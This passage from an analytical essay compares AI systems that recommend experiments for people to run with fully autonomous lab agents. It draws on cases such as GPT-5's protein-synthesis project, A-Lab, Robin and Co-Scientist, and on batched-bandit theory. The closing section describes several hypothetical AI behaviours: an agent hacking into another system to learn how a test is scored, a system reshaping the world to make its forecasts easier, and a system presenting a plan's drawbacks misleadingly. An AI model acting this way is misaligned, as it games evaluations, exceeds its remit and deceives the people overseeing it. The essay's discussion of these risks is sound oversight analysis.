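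The largest project so far is a collaboration between OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks on cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of DNA, chemicals and lysate (the contents of broken-open cells) instead of in living cells. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how GPT-5 proposed recipes, a program rejected those the equipment could not run, and Ginkgo's robots mixed and measured the rest. GPT-5 then used the results to design the next round.

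In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 recipes. (The paper gives a total of 36,000 for all the plates run in the project.) The best recipe made a test protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre.

Besides loading the machines, people wrote the robots' instructions, reformulated several chemicals after GPT-5 noted large differences between repeated tests, and bought many of the additional chemicals it suggested. After the third round, they also introduced a different DNA template and a better way of preparing lysate. At the same time, they gave GPT-5 internet access, data analysis software, more detailed measurements, and the paper that described the record recipe. Results improved sharply in the next round, but nobody can tell how much each change contributed because so many were made at once.

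Part of the saving probably did not come from GPT-5's choices. A litre of the mixture cost $1,676 with the earlier recipe and about $1,280 with the new one. In the earlier recipe, everything except the lysate and DNA cost about $143 per litre, so at least $250 of the saving came from using less lysate and DNA. The paper lists the new amounts of both as standard for its reactions, so GPT-5 does not seem to have chosen them. It may still deserve credit for finding recipes that produced more protein with less of these two ingredients.

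OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) credits the model in its title, but the paper reports no comparison with random recipes or Bayesian optimisation. Its figures for the previous record come from another group's publication, not a side-by-side test. Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, a summary of an interview with Ginkgo's Jason Kelly, attributes the result to running experiments around the clock and sharing data between many parallel tests, not to the model being smarter than scientists. The project therefore shows that a language model can run a long series of useful experiments, but not that it chose them better than another method would have.

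GPT-5 did make some good suggestions. Before it had seen the paper on the record recipe, it proposed replacing an expensive group of ingredients with cheaper building blocks, a change that turned out to be central to that recipe. This is evidence that general knowledge of chemistry can guide experiments. It fits Barak's view that much of an agent's ability comes from its training on existing text.

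In a more recent project, a large batch of experiments relied on one mistaken assumption. IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现* reported in December 2026 on a system that Google and the company Molecule.one built around the model Gemini 4 Argon. The system proposed a way to remove a single nitrogen atom from a molecule and planned 384 experiments, which chemists adjusted before robots ran them. Almost all failed. The chemists then discovered that two starting materials used in nearly every experiment reacted badly with each other, which neither they nor the system had foreseen.

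One experiment without that pair had worked. The system planned 96 more experiments with different materials, and 37 succeeded. The later round clearly benefited from the first, but running a few varied experiments before the other 380 might have revealed the problem with far less work.

People also chose which questions to pursue in a yeast laboratory at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists build an AI that can propose experiments, run them and learn* reports that the laboratory's software generated 1,933 hypotheses about 16 amino acids, and the researchers selected those about five of them. A language model helped design the tests, and robots did much of the physical work.

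### When the laboratory misreads its results

A loop that chooses good experiments can still reach wrong conclusions if it misinterprets the results. The best-known dispute about this concerns A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders. In 2023 its developers published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, which claimed the lab had made 41 new materials from 58 targets in 17 days.

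A-Lab starts with up to five recipes for each target material, suggested by models trained on published syntheses. Robots mix and heat the ingredients, then measure the product by X-ray diffraction, in which the pattern of scattered X-rays depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software compares the pattern with those of known and predicted materials. If the target makes up half the product or less, an active learning program uses the reactions seen so far to suggest another recipe.

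Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the automatic analysis of diffraction patterns was unreliable and often overlooked explanations based on known materials. They also found that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials in which different elements share the same positions in the crystal. The predictions had assigned each element its own position, which made these materials look new.

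A diffraction pattern that fits the target material is weak evidence that the target was made if a known material would fit the pattern just as well. Leeman and colleagues recommend checking every known material that could plausibly form under the same conditions.

A-Lab's developers later corrected the paper and removed "novel" from its title. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They reanalysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, leaving four inconclusive. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful even if some elements share positions, so many of the products that Leeman and colleagues considered already known can still count as successes. The developers largely concede the point about novelty but maintain that A-Lab usually made its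 target materials.

The corrected results also show how much A-Lab relied on existing records. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that recipes based on the literature produced 30 of the 36 confirmed materials. Active learning produced the other six, all of which had a yield of zero with the first recipes. A-Lab used active learning only on targets that those recipes had missed, so these counts don't fairly compare the two methods. Still, active learning produced only six of the 23 remaining targets with a clear outcome.

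Errors in reading the results can also affect which experiments come next, and faster robots would not prevent this. If the software mistakes a known by-product for the target, A-Lab stops looking for a better recipe. If the software fails to recognise the target, A-Lab runs more experiments to make a material it has already made.

Researchers who use A-Lab now have people check its analyses. *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a dataset from the laboratory, contains 1,950 automatic analyses. Experts reviewed each one and redid those they judged wrong. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), experts also made the final identification. Such checks do not show whether a material is new to science. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) describes a later project that made seven of 16 predicted materials,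 six of which other researchers had already reported.

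## What is lost when people carry out the recommended queries

In A-Lab, robots made the materials and people later checked the readings. With an adviser, people also run the tests. The adviser can match an agent only if people return for new advice often enough, run the tests it recommends and report everything they observe. Depending on the problem, failing to do one of these may make almost no difference or may make the answer impossible to find.

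### The cost of fewer rounds

Suppose the hardness at which seals start to leak could be any of 1,000 positions on a scale. Each pressure test reliably shows whether the cut-off is above or below a chosen point. If staff can run only one round of tests, they must test all 999 boundaries between neighbouring positions.

With two rounds, they can start with 31 evenly spaced tests, which narrow the cut-off to at most 32 positions, and then test the 31 boundaries between those positions. Three rounds of nine tests each reduce the possible positions from 1,000 to 100, then 10, then one.

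| Rounds | Tests in each round | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | 999 |
| 2 | 31 | 62 |
| 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 |

For *r* rounds, the total is about *r*(1000^(1/*r*) − 1) tests. Going from one round to ten saves 989 tests. The second round saves 937 of these, the third saves 35, and the last seven together save only 17.

If staff can run only 27 tests, fewer rounds give a less precise answer. One round narrows the cut-off to a range of about 36 positions, two rounds narrow it to about five, and three rounds identify it exactly. An adviser that staff consult three times therefore loses little here compared with an agent that reacts to every test.

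### Choosing between options in a few batches

A few rounds can also be enough when staff have to keep using the options they are testing. Suppose the factory will coat 65,536 seals with one of two greases and doesn't know which lasts longer. This is a bandit problem, and the loss, called regret, is the expected number of extra failures compared with using the better grease for every seal.

*Batched bandit problems* (Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues, 2015) analysed a simple plan for such cases. Staff coat half of each batch with each grease and compare the results when the batch ends. Once one grease is clearly better, they use only that one. If neither is clearly better by the last batch, they use the one with the higher average, because the results of further testing would come too late to use.

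With *M* batches and *T* trials, the worst-case loss is about:

T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

This leaves out constants and logarithms, so the comparison between rows in the table matters more than the exact figures.

| Batches | Worst-case loss for 65,536 seals |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65,536 |
| 2 | 1,600 |
| 3 | 570 |
| 4 | 370 |
| 5 | 310 |
| A new decision after every seal | 256 |

This small number of batches is enough because a large difference between the greases shows up quickly, while a small one causes few extra failures per seal. It takes about 1/Δ² trials to detect a difference of Δ in their success rates. The loss is greatest when a difference becomes clear just after a new batch has started, because staff then keep using the worse grease until that batch ends. If one batch ends at trial *t* and the next at trial *t′*, a difference that staff narrowly missed at trial *t* is about 1/√*t*, so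 the loss by trial *t′* is about *t′*/√*t*.

To keep this loss near √*T*, which is 256 here, the first four batches should end after 256, 4,096, 16,384 and 32,768 seals, with a fifth batch for the rest. The total of 65,536 seals is 256, 16, 4 and 2 times the number coated by the end of each of the first four batches. Each of these ratios is the square root of the one before, and repeated square roots reduce even a huge number to 2 in a few steps. The number of steps is log₂ log₂ *T*, which is 4 here and would be 5 for 4.3 billion seals.

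In *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2019) extended the result to any number of options by dropping those that fall clearly behind after each batch. They proved that about log log *T* batches are necessary and sufficient to come close to the best worst-case loss. They also found that using earlier results to set the size of the next batch hardly helps, so an adviser could give staff the whole timetable at the start.

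But the batches should differ in size, although Perchet and colleagues note that equal batches are common in clinical trials. With five equal batches, the factory would coat about 6,550 seals with each grease before its first comparison. If one grease never worked, the factory would lose all of those seals, compared with 128 if the first batch contained only 256 seals.

More batches help when the difference is large, because an agent that reacts to every result can then do far better than the worst case. Gao and colleagues show that about log *T* batches, or roughly 11 for the factory, are enough to match that agent. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) proves that using more batches than that improves the result by at most a constant factor. *Optimal Batched Linear Bandits* (2024) adds that no method with one or two batches can achieve the lowest possible long-run loss on every problem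 of the kind it studies.

In Perchet and colleagues' simulations, a standard adaptive method usually lost less than their plan. But with bell-curve noise and 10,000 to 40,000 trials, their plan did better with five batches than the standard method with about 50. In a medical trial that measured results after six months, their plan would take a year and a half, while the standard method could take 28 years because it could need 56 batches.

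These results assume that each option's success rate stays the same, that trials are independent, and that staff know the total number of trials in advance. They also assume that every option is available from the start, which is often untrue when the system is looking for information, because one result may reveal what to ask next.

### Writing out a response to every result

An adviser could save staff from returning for instructions after each test by giving them a contingent plan, which sets out the next test for every possible result. For the 1,000 hardness positions, the plan would contain the same 999 tests that staff would have to run in a single round. Staff using the plan would follow only one path through it and run at most ten tests.

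If each test has *m* possible results and staff run *d* tests, a complete plan can need this many entries:

(m^d − 1) / (m − 1)

The number of entries grows exponentially because each result needs its own next test, which has several results of its own. Going from ten yes/no tests to twenty raises the maximum from 1,023 entries to more than a million. With ten possible results per test, the maximum for ten tests is more than 1.1 billion.

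Some plans are much shorter because different histories lead to the same decision. If only the number of leaks matters, not their order, the plan for ten yes/no tests needs 55 entries, and for twenty it needs 210. This is why Wald's test fits on a card. A program can also work out each entry when staff need it, as the network in Deep Adaptive Design does.

However, a contingent plan covers only the kinds of result somebody expected. If a seal swells instead of leaking, a plan that lists only "leaks" and "holds" gives no next step. Written documents are even harder to plan for, because a maintenance log might mention a repair, a supplier or a machine the adviser has never heard of.

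### A few large rounds or dozens of small steps

Laboratory work often suits an adviser because many tests can run at the same time. GPT-5's protein project tested an average of about 4,900 recipes in each of its six rounds. Robots ran those tests, but the number of rounds would not have put GPT-5 at a disadvantage if people had run them and entered the results correctly.

Web research usually needs many more exchanges. With keyword search, Wang and colleagues' search-and-visit agents called their model an average of 15.9 times per question on HotpotQA, 28.7 times on MuSiQue and 64.1 times on the hardest set. The number of steps that depend on each other is smaller, because agents also make searches that lead nowhere. But an adviser that worked this way would need someone to run dozens of searches for a single question and paste in the results of each one.

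In the hardness example, staff can make up for missing rounds by running more tests, but this is rarely practical in web research. The question about the bakery's pump took three searches in sequence, but would take 10,401 in a single round.

### What people changed in two drug searches

In May 2026 *Nature* published two papers on systems that propose experiments for people to perform. According to Nature Asia, both teams said that a scientist would always be involved.

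One of the systems, Robin, comes from the research organisation FutureHouse. An earlier version of the paper, *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025), describes a search for drugs to treat dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin reviewed 151 papers and proposed helping certain eye cells swallow and clear away debris. It then reviewed about 400 papers to find 30 existing drugs that might do this, and ranked them. People tested the top five.

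Robin's analysis software found that one of the first drugs tested, Y-27632, had the desired effect. On Robin's recommendation, people then measured gene activity in treated cells, and Robin proposed a second set of drugs. People tested ten of these, and a glaucoma drug called ripasudil worked best. It acts on the same enzyme as Y-27632, which suggests that the first round helped guide the second. But the researchers did not compare the two rounds with testing fifteen drugs at once, so it is unclear how much the feedback added.

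People also changed the test. Robin had suggested giving the cells fragments of the eye's light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads "due to availability". A drug that helps cells swallow beads may not help them clear natural debris equally well. An automated laboratory without the fragments would also have needed a substitute, so this loss did not come from relying on people. Robin also gave only outlines of its experiments, so people had to work out the exact procedures.

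Robin's software found that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake of beads 7.5-fold, while the researchers' own analysis found a 1.75-fold increase. Both results suggest that the drug worked, but a system that relied on the first figure could greatly overestimate the drug's effect.

The other system, Google's Co-Scientist, generates hypotheses and ranks them by comparing them with one another. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), it looked for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Cancer specialists chose five of its 30 top-ranked candidates to test, based on how the drugs might act on the disease. Three inhibited leukaemia cells. The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this cancer. Experts chose three of these, and one worked.

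These success rates reflect the specialists' choices as well as Co-Scientist's suggestions. The specialists may have removed weak candidates from the first list or passed over good ones. Nobody tested the other 25 candidates, so Co-Scientist could not learn whether any of them would have worked. Gottweis and colleagues list training on experimental feedback as a possible improvement.

Neither paper compares people with machines carrying out the same recommendations. The papers show what people change and leave out, but not how much an agent would have gained.

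### Changes and results that go unreported

If staff report a change to a test, the adviser can still interpret the result correctly. In the earlier pump example, the expected information gain was 0.27 bits for running C's seals on the day line and 0.11 bits for inspecting the old press. If staff inspect the press instead and say so, the adviser learns less in that round, but its beliefs still match the evidence. If they record the inspection as a day-line test, the adviser will put too much trust in the result.

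Occasional mistakes make tests less informative even when the adviser allows for them. Suppose a mistake makes one test in ten give a random result. The day-line test is then right 77% of the time instead of 80%, and its information gain falls by a fifth, to 0.21 bits. Mistakes do more damage in a long chain of tests, because each one can misdirect later tests. If staff enter 5% of readings wrongly, they have a 60% chance of completing ten halvings without an error.

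Gwern argues that people can eventually do more harm than good in such a system. He gives the example of advanced chess, in which a person and a program play as a team. People once improved the team's play by choosing among the program's suggested moves, but by about 2007 their mistakes, including misclicks, were increasingly deciding games. However, a chess program has the position of every piece, whereas a factory's sensors may miss something a person could notice, such as the smell of burnt rubber.

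An incomplete report can lose much of the information from a test, even when staff carry out the test perfectly. Suppose C's seals leak either 10% or 30% of the time, with both rates equally likely, and staff test ten seals. Learning how many leaked gives the adviser an average of 0.37 bits of information about the leak rate, while learning only whether any leaked gives 0.14 bits, a loss of more than 60%.

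Agents have an advantage here because machines can record everything they do. *On the formalization and reuse of scientific research*, a paper by developers of the Robot Scientist Adam, calls comprehensive records a natural by-product of how such robots work. People often leave out failures, and Gottweis and colleagues say Co-Scientist lacks access to negative results.

Published accounts can also conflict. Ghareeb and colleagues report that people tested five of Robin's candidates in the first round, but FutureHouse's announcement, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), gives the number as ten. A system that learned from the announcement might conclude that five more candidates had failed.

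Staff can avoid some of these losses by sending the adviser the instruments' original data instead of a summary. The researchers did this with Robin, uploading the raw measurements along with details of the experiment.

### Refusing a harmful query

An informative test can still do damage. Running pumps at extreme pressure until they burst might quickly reveal which seals are weakest, but it could injure someone. Expected information gain measures only what a test would reveal, so a system that ranks tests by that score alone could put this one first. If the system only recommends tests, a person can refuse to run it.

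Refusing a test also gives up information. If staff rejected the day-line test and inspected the press instead, they would lose 0.16 bits in that round, though later tests might recover some of this. If no safe test can separate the two causes, staff will not learn which one is responsible.

Gathering information can also change the thing under study. Gwern repeats Nick Bostrom's warning that questions may become easier for a system to answer if it simplifies or controls the world. Suppose the manager asks how many pumps will leak next month. A system that controlled production could make its forecast more reliable by shutting down the night line, but this would not help anyone find out why the pumps leak.

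An agent can also go far outside its task to get information. For example, an agent taking a test might break into another computer system to find out how the examiners will score its answers.

Being able to refuse a recommended query helps only if people can recognise the danger. Gwern cites Stuart Armstrong's point that a system's summary of a plan may leave out an important drawback or present it favourably. Gwern also expects people to check a tool's answers less as they come to trust it. Someone could carefully review six rounds of laboratory work, but would probably pay less attention by the sixtieth step of a web search.

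People could reduce this burden by letting the system read public documents without approval. The system would only recommend queries that use up materials, change equipment or contact someone, and people would review those.
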